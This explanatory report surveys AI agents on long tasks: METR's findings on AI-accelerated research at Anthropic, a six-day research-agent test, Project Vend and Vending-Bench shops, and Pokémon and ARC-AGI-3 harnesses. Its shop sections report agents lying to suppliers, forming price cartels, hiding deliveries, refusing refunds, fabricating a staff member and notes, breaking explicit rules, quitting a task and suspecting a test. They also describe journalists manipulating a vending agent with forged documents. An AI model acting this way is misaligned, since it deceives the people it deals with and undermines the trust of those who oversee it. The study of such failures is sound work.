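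METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the faster pace is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

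METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, a company that now moves at 1.9 times its old pace would have reached about 1.2 times without AI.

Yet the agents seldom worked alone on anything important. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

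Agents that people supervise closely can therefore produce large gains, though smaller ones than people feel. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. The estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the smaller gain. Someone who does 55% of her job 12 times as fast and the rest at her old pace is only about twice as fast overall. Even if agents did that 55% instantly, she would be only 2.2 times as fast unless they also took over some of the rest.

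There are several reasons to doubt the factor of two. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly in the years before. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments.

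Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other companies speed up. McCandlish accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check but still thinks they were justified. METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. METR deserves some credit for changing its mind, since according to Zvi its team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it looked at the data.

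### Six days without a supervisor

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test of what agents do with a whole research project and nobody to correct them, which the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic can't show. A team centred at Princeton ran the test, and its core members include Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers on AI listed their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer each question in a paper of their own.

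The team calls this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. The answers weren't on the internet or in the model's training data, so the agent couldn't look them up or remember them. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' records to find out why. The agents had some good ideas, including some that impressed the reviewers, but they tested them on poor or artificial data, got discouraging results and dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. As in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, an early decision determined most of what followed.

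Both agents finished hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so lack of resources wasn't the problem. They could see the balance, and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. They also broke explicit rules on how long the paper should be, how long to explore and how often to ask for an automated review.

The automated reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding a caveat to the claim and carrying on, whereas a human researcher who learned that her data were too weak for her claim might collect better data or change the question. A verifier helps only if the agent can act on the objection. In programming, the objection is often a failed test that points to a particular line, but the objection that an experiment doesn't answer the question may require the agent to abandon three days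 of work.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. This might explain a lukewarm review better than it explains half-spent budgets or broken page limits, which anyone can check without knowing the field.

The test also allowed the agents unusually little help. A supervisor could have told them on the second day that their data were too poor to rule out the best idea, and reminded them how much money was left. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful longer tasks, which would have taken a person a working day at most.

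## Agents that run small businesses

Running a snack shop takes little expertise. The shopkeeper has to notice when the crisps are running low, find a wholesaler, set prices above cost and answer customers. But each decision limits later ones for weeks. A shopkeeper who promises a customer six cans at $2 each by Friday has to order them by Tuesday, set them aside and remember the price. Customers also bargain, complain and sometimes lie. Because the individual decisions are easy, a failing shop is fairly good evidence that the agent running it can't stay consistent.

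### Claudius

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

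Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

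One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, though they made up nearly all its customers. That discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss on an item that costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

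On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it announced that it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

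Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or why it ended. Claudius recovered by adding another false entry to its record, so its return to normal behaviour didn't mean that it had found its mistake.

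### More tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports a much better result. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and money-losing weeks became rare. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Anthropic had also given Claudius better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser, set reminders, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering anything. It still couldn't make purchases itself, so a person checked each one.

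New instructions also required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. Customers paid more and waited longer as a result, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to manage Claudius. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire sale. Seymour refused over a hundred of Claudius' requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects the business began to make money in spite of Seymour.

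Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" and were still doing so when staff found them in the morning. Seymour was also careless with figures. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and understated the gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25. A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

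The agents also came close to breaking the law. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In both cases a person stepped in before any harm was done.

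### A coup at the *Wall Street Journal*

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, who described it in an article carried by To Vima, received the deliveries, stocked the machine and recorded what was inside. It had no sensors or locks, so customers were trusted to pay.

The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages with her, it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a company rule that didn't exist and told it to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the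 purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week, the second version arrived, with Sonnet 4.5 and a second agent, Seymour Cash. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. But Long produced a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun, along with minutes of an invented board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the board's decision and accepted it, and everything was free again.

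Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius' context window may have filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals. This might explain a gradual loosening of discipline, but it is a less convincing explanation for the second takeover, because a model could accept a forged document as real on its first day. Neither Claudius nor Seymour had a dependable way to find out who was entitled to change its instructions.

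By persisting, customers exposed a fault that neither the newer model nor the manager had fixed. A simple software restriction might have helped more. If only one verified account could change the payment policy, customers could not make the crisps free by arguing with Claudius. The agent would also be less autonomous, because a person would have to control that account.

Project Vend can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions in the same period, and its employees gradually tired of demanding discounts. Some of the improvement clearly came from the tools and procedures, since displaying an item's cost or collecting payment in advance would have helped the old model too. To measure the model's contribution, testers have to run the same shop many times with different models.

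### The simulated shop

Andon Labs had built such a test before it opened the real shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent searched for products, emailed wholesalers, waited a few days for delivery and instructed a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies.

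A formula determined how much customers bought. Each product had a normal level of sales, a reference price and a sensitivity to price. If an item normally sold ten units a day and lost 2% of its sales for every 1% above the reference price, charging 10% above that price would cut sales to eight units a day. The weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products also affected sales.

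A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent could see only the last 30,000 at any time and had to save older information in notes. The score was the agent's net worth, made up of its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model made five runs, and one person also played for five hours.

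| | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped (average) | Day memory filled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
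| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average combines three runs that made money with two that didn't. The worst run ended with $476, which is the starting money minus twelve daily fees, and the other unsuccessful run can't have ended with more than $500. The three profitable runs must therefore have averaged almost $3,400. The person earned much less than that but completed only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs lasted up to 222.

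Most failures began when an agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. It told its assistant to do this on the morning of the expected delivery date in the wholesaler's email, but the goods often came later that day, so the assistant reported an error. A person would have waited and tried again, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, though the goods had arrived, and gave the supplier one second to pay compensation. o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later it noticed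 the date on a delivery email, restocked and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused these breakdowns. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Nine models provide weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory filled. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even this wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, since a model that does less each day takes more simulated days both to fill its memory and to stop selling.

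Two other results better support Backlund and Petersson's view. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it more memory. So a full memory didn't make an agent fail immediately, although losing an old order or a supplier's address could still have hurt it weeks later.

### A year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation harder and longer. Agents run the machine for a year and write 60 to 100 million tokens in that time. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The final score counts only money in the bank, so an agent can no longer raise it by filling a storeroom, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in its best run.

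In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $35 for the earlier Grok 4.3. Every model gets the same tools, so the wide range of scores reflects how well each model runs the shop. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that affected every model in the benchmark's first version. They also find good suppliers or bargain persistently.

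According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in the simulation, four times Astra's result. The estimate is based on earning $206 a day for 302 days, and nobody has actually earned that much running the machine.

The balances also leave out costs that a real owner would pay. A year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in usage fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which scored 93% as much. The simulated assistant who fills the machine is also unpaid. Three visits a week at $20 each would cost $3,120 a year, about a fifth of Astra's final balance and a third of Claude Opus 5.5's.

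### Cartels and invented prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other but are scored separately. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. The agents didn't always honour such agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

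The next table shows the results of five newer models and the behavior Andon Labs observed. The arena scores are averages from four games between GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Balance alone | Balance against rivals | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
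| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number deliberately. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the reduced amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

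Lying can therefore help an agent in a particular negotiation, but the best overall result came from a model that didn't lie. Conduct also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found better behaviour and lower earnings than in earlier Claude models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the old misconduct. A company that replaces the model behind its purchasing agent would need to check the agent's honesty again, even if the new model scores higher.

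It is hard to know how far this behaviour would carry over to real suppliers, because models may realise that the shop isn't real. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested, and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a price sensitivity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

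The model's suspicions were partly right, since the test includes dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, according to its published description. A model that thinks a complaint is part of a test may refuse a refund it would give a real customer. It may also behave better because it suspects that someone is watching. Real shops avoid some of this uncertainty, but even in Project Vend, Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler.

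### Shops with human staff

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger premises. In 2026 it leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Another of its agents, Luna, manages a shop with a three-year lease and human employees. In both businesses, people do the physical work and the agent manages.

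Ordering too much is a bigger problem for a café than for a vending machine, because tomatoes rot within days, while surplus cans can be sold the next month. Human employees could catch such an error before the order goes out, which makes it harder to tell how well Mona would manage without them.

Strong early sales aren't good evidence of Mona's ability either. The PYMNTS report covered two weeks of trading, and a café run by an AI attracts curious visitors and press coverage that an ordinary café wouldn't get. Mona might deserve credit if customers kept coming back after the novelty wore off and the café covered its rent and wages.

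Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers more shops but has a similar limitation. It lists seven real vending machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine. It specifies that the sales figure is not profit, and an agent can have high sales while losing money, for example by selling tungsten cubes below cost.

### One shop is one run

A public demonstration usually gives an agent one attempt. If Andon Labs had run Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once in the original Vending-Bench, it would have had a 60% chance of seeing a profitable run and a 40% chance of seeing a failure, and either could have made a memorable story about what agents can do. A real shop involves thousands of decisions, but they aren't independent tests, because one false belief about a delivery or a discount can affect all the later ones.

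Demonstrations are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. One forged document was enough to show that a customer could overrule Claudius and Seymour. But the nearly 70 journalists who competed to trick the vending machine were much harder on it than most customers would be, so the demonstration didn't show how many customers would try.

Although such attacks are rare, a business can't dismiss them. If one customer in a thousand tries to cheat a shop that serves a hundred people a day, the shop will face an attempt about every ten days. An online shop would face attempts far more often, and people who found a trick that worked could share it.

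The sponsors also have an interest in how people see these experiments. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs' business is testing and running such agents. Both published embarrassing failures, which makes their reports more credible, but an amusing failure is also good publicity. Their interpretations deserve more caution than the events they describe. Stern called the newsroom machine a complete disaster, while Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, saw enormous progress and a list of things to fix.

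*AutoVend* (2026) notes that a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It scores separate parts of the work at each site and tracks them over time. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops, which should make it easier to recognise weaknesses that appear only when agents run vending machines.

For real shops, the most important missing figure is the amount of human help. Suppose a shop makes a profit of $300 a month, but an employee spends five hours a week calming customers and cancelling bad contracts. At $20 an hour, that help costs about $400 a month, which turns the profit into a loss. Anthropic says that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support" in the second phase, for deliveries and for getting out of trouble with customers. It doesn't report the hours, so outsiders can't calculate whether the shop would have earned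 enough to pay for them.

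## Agents that play long video games

Children have been finishing Pokémon Red since the 1990s. The player walks a character through towns, caves and offices, catches creatures and trains them to fight, wins eight badges and then beats the champion. No single move is hard, but an AI agent needs thousands or tens of thousands of them, and some goals take hours to reach. For example, a player who overlooks a key card on the floor of an office building can't open the doors there and continue the story.

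David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. According to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, independent developers then set up similar streams for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, and the companies later provided some support. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that the game tracks a model's decisions towards a goal over a long period, whereas ordinary benchmarks grade single answers. Nobody has to restock shelves or calm customers in a game, so most of the help an agent gets is software, which its developer can describe.

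### From Mt. Moon to the champion

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym in Pokémon. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how the game returned Claude to a healing station near a cave called Mt. Moon, and Claude wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave. One of its better runs ended because it didn't realise that it had to talk to a character called Bill.

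Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first well-known model to finish a Pokémon game. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started its stream on 28 March 2025. It completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, on 2 May after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report. A person needs about 25 hours for the main story of FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, so Gemini took more than 30 times as long. Zhang was still building the harness during this run. A second run, which he promised to leave uninterrupted, took about 406 hours.

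Next, OpenAI's o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. These steps are almost certainly the models' turns, each of which can contain several button presses, although TechRadar treats them as the character's footsteps. In a later run on FireRed, Claude Fable 5 pressed buttons nearly 6,000 times before winning the first badge.

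Claude didn't finish Red until May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a forum post by regular viewers of the stream, describes where each version got stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. It spent about 50,000 of them in the office building because it kept ignoring the key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion full of switches and barriers.

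Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only 30,000 steps, then got stuck for months on puzzles that required pushing boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.7 solved the puzzles and won. The post calls 4.7 smarter than its predecessors, but not by a big leap. This fits what Hershey had told Engadget a year earlier, that he thought a tiny set of extra skills might be enough to beat the game.

Progress was faster after that. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's, though Gemini could also write its own route-finding programs. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using only screenshots. The next month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had done the same.

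Several models can now finish, so speed is a better way to tell them apart. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counted how many frames of Pokémon Blue each model needed to win the first badge. At about 60 frames a second, the counts come to 45 minutes of game time for Claude Opus 5, 79 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than two hours for Grok 4.6. The human record is 11 minutes, set by someone who had practised the route, so it is a much higher standard than an ordinary child's first game.

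### What the harness supplied

These completions are not comparable, because the models played with very different amounts of help. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a screen overlay to make sense of the pixel art. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had more help.

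| Run | What the model saw | Help with finding the way | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshots with an overlay, and text taken from the game's memory | Navigation tool | Notes, and a second Claude that criticised its work |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Screenshots, and selected data from the game's memory | Text map of explored areas, and a helper agent that planned routes | Helper agent for boulder puzzles, and regular summaries |
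| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Screenshots with walkable squares highlighted, and a zoom tool | The highlighted squares | Notes and saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots only | None | Not published |

Step counts are a poor measure of skill unless the rules for a step are the same. If the exit from a room is twelve squares to the right and five up, an agent with a route-planning tool can leave in one step. An agent that can press five buttons per step needs at least four steps, and one that can press only one button per step needs 17. The rules differed even within the Claude stream, where Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue longer sequences of buttons than earlier versions could. One commenter thought Opus 4.7 might have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

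Developers can also change the harness mid-game. Zhang did so openly during Gemini's first run, and told viewers it wasn't cheating because the project was still in development. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, which compared the two streams, warned that they were not a rigorous benchmark. If a developer sees an agent fail at a boulder puzzle and adds a helper for boulder puzzles, the agent's later success is partly due to the developer's work.

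In an extreme case, the software around the model can handle most of what is needed to play a game. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week. It chose from a list of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

A minimal harness removes most of this uncertainty. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes one that the blogger qingze built in about 800 lines of code. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. A summary replaced the rest of its record every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first badge of FireRed after 1,785 turns, which took 6 hours 45 minutes and cost $65.40. A person takes two and a half to three hours to get that far, so Fable 5 took less than three times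 as long. This was a single run through the easiest tenth of the game, so we can't conclude from it that Fable 5 would finish.

When two models use the same harness, a difference in results is better evidence of ability. Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sequel Pokémon Crystal. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, the newer model won all 16 badges and completed the game, while the older one had four. Luck could decide a single race, but a margin as large as 12 badges makes that less likely.

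### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 allows the opposite comparison, in which the model stays the same and the harness changes. It is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent solved 60% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

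ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the day the model launched in September 2026. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

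| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but the harness deleted the oldest once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reported the combined effect, so it isn't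 clear how much each change contributed.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores come from different harnesses. Both the model and the harness made a large difference. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points higher than Sol. At maximum effort, the adapter added another 36 points, bringing the score close to the maximum.

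Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the same model completed every level with the company's own harness. This result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product, but it suggests that Opus 5 could already solve these games and that its score with the Standard harness greatly understated this ability.

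ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it puts every company's models under the same conditions. OpenAI prefers settings that match its products. OpenAI's argument is stronger for a business that wants to know what an agent will do in daily use, since the business will use those settings too. The Standard harness is better for judging whether Astra is a more capable model than Opus 5.

### Four ways to get stuck

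Newer models have most clearly improved at vision. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches on Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 saw them without using the zoom tool that Hershey had added, and Fable 5 needed no overlay. However, a commenter on the *A year late* post argued that Opus 4.6 had also seen the switch but dismissed it as decoration. If so, it failed partly because it didn't check which tile in the room looked different from the others.

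False notes can do more damage than missing ones. In one of qingze's early runs, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on this for more than 1,800 turns, even though the live screen showed otherwise. Opus 4.5 recorded wrong connections between switches and barriers throughout its months in the mansion. Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a boulder switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. Opus 4.7's notes were good enough for it to solve the same boulder puzzles several times.

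Newer models also escape from loops sooner, but Opus 4.7 often left a cave it could have finished, did something else and had to walk back. Earlier versions did worse. When confused, they used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave and resets its puzzles, and then had to start again. Google observed something similar in Gemini 2.5 Pro and called it "Agent Panic". PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* reports that the model fixated on escaping when its Pokémon were in poor health.

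Models still have a weak memory for places. In an unfamiliar game, Fable 5 stood in front of a Pokémon Center at turn 456 and walked past it. At turn 1,570, a character sent it to that building, and it wrote the errand down correctly. Four hundred turns later, it was still guessing where the building was. It had begun to draw a map in its notes with its own symbols, but the map didn't include the Pokémon Center.

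### A game the model already knew

Memorised knowledge makes Pokémon results look better than they would on a new game. Guides to Red and FireRed are widely available online, and language models have learned from them. In qingze's FireRed run, the prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on memory, but 141 turns before the game first mentioned "Oak's Parcel", the model wrote in its notes that it had to collect the item. The instruction couldn't work very well, because a model needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a menu.

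To test how much this knowledge helped, qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* gave Fable 5 the same harness and 2,000 turns in a fan-made game released in January 2026.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Time Fable 5 took | 6 hours 45 minutes | 8 hours 43 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times it described itself as "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

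Fable 5 took less than three times as long as a person in FireRed and about nine to thirteen times as long in the unfamiliar game. A memorised guide does not explain the whole gap, because the new game begins in a difficult maze, as qingze acknowledges. There was also only one run of each game. A better test would rearrange the map of FireRed and change nothing else, so that the model's memory would mislead it.

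Fable 5 also failed three times to cross an early route in Pokémon Crystal. The blogger suggests that the model remembers Crystal in less detail. But Crystal is famous too, and a single awkward ledge could have caused all three failures.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their models on Pokémon specifically. Anthropic had a motive, since it displays Claude's games at conferences. One commenter on *A year late* doubted that Anthropic had done this, arguing that it would have done so earlier and that Claude improved gradually. Training on the game alone hasn't made it easy for smaller systems. The agents in *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned by playing and completed only the opening part.

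Models have also improved at games they can't have memorised. ARC-AGI-3 uses new games, and Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the same harness. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended, although the first Slay the Spire was well documented. General ability therefore explains a good part of the progress. The harness explains much of the difference between published results. Because models have memorised Pokémon guides, their results in Pokémon are a poor predictor of how an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment, such as a company's internal software, unless the agent is given a good guide to it.

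## Is the work too hard, or is the training signal missing?

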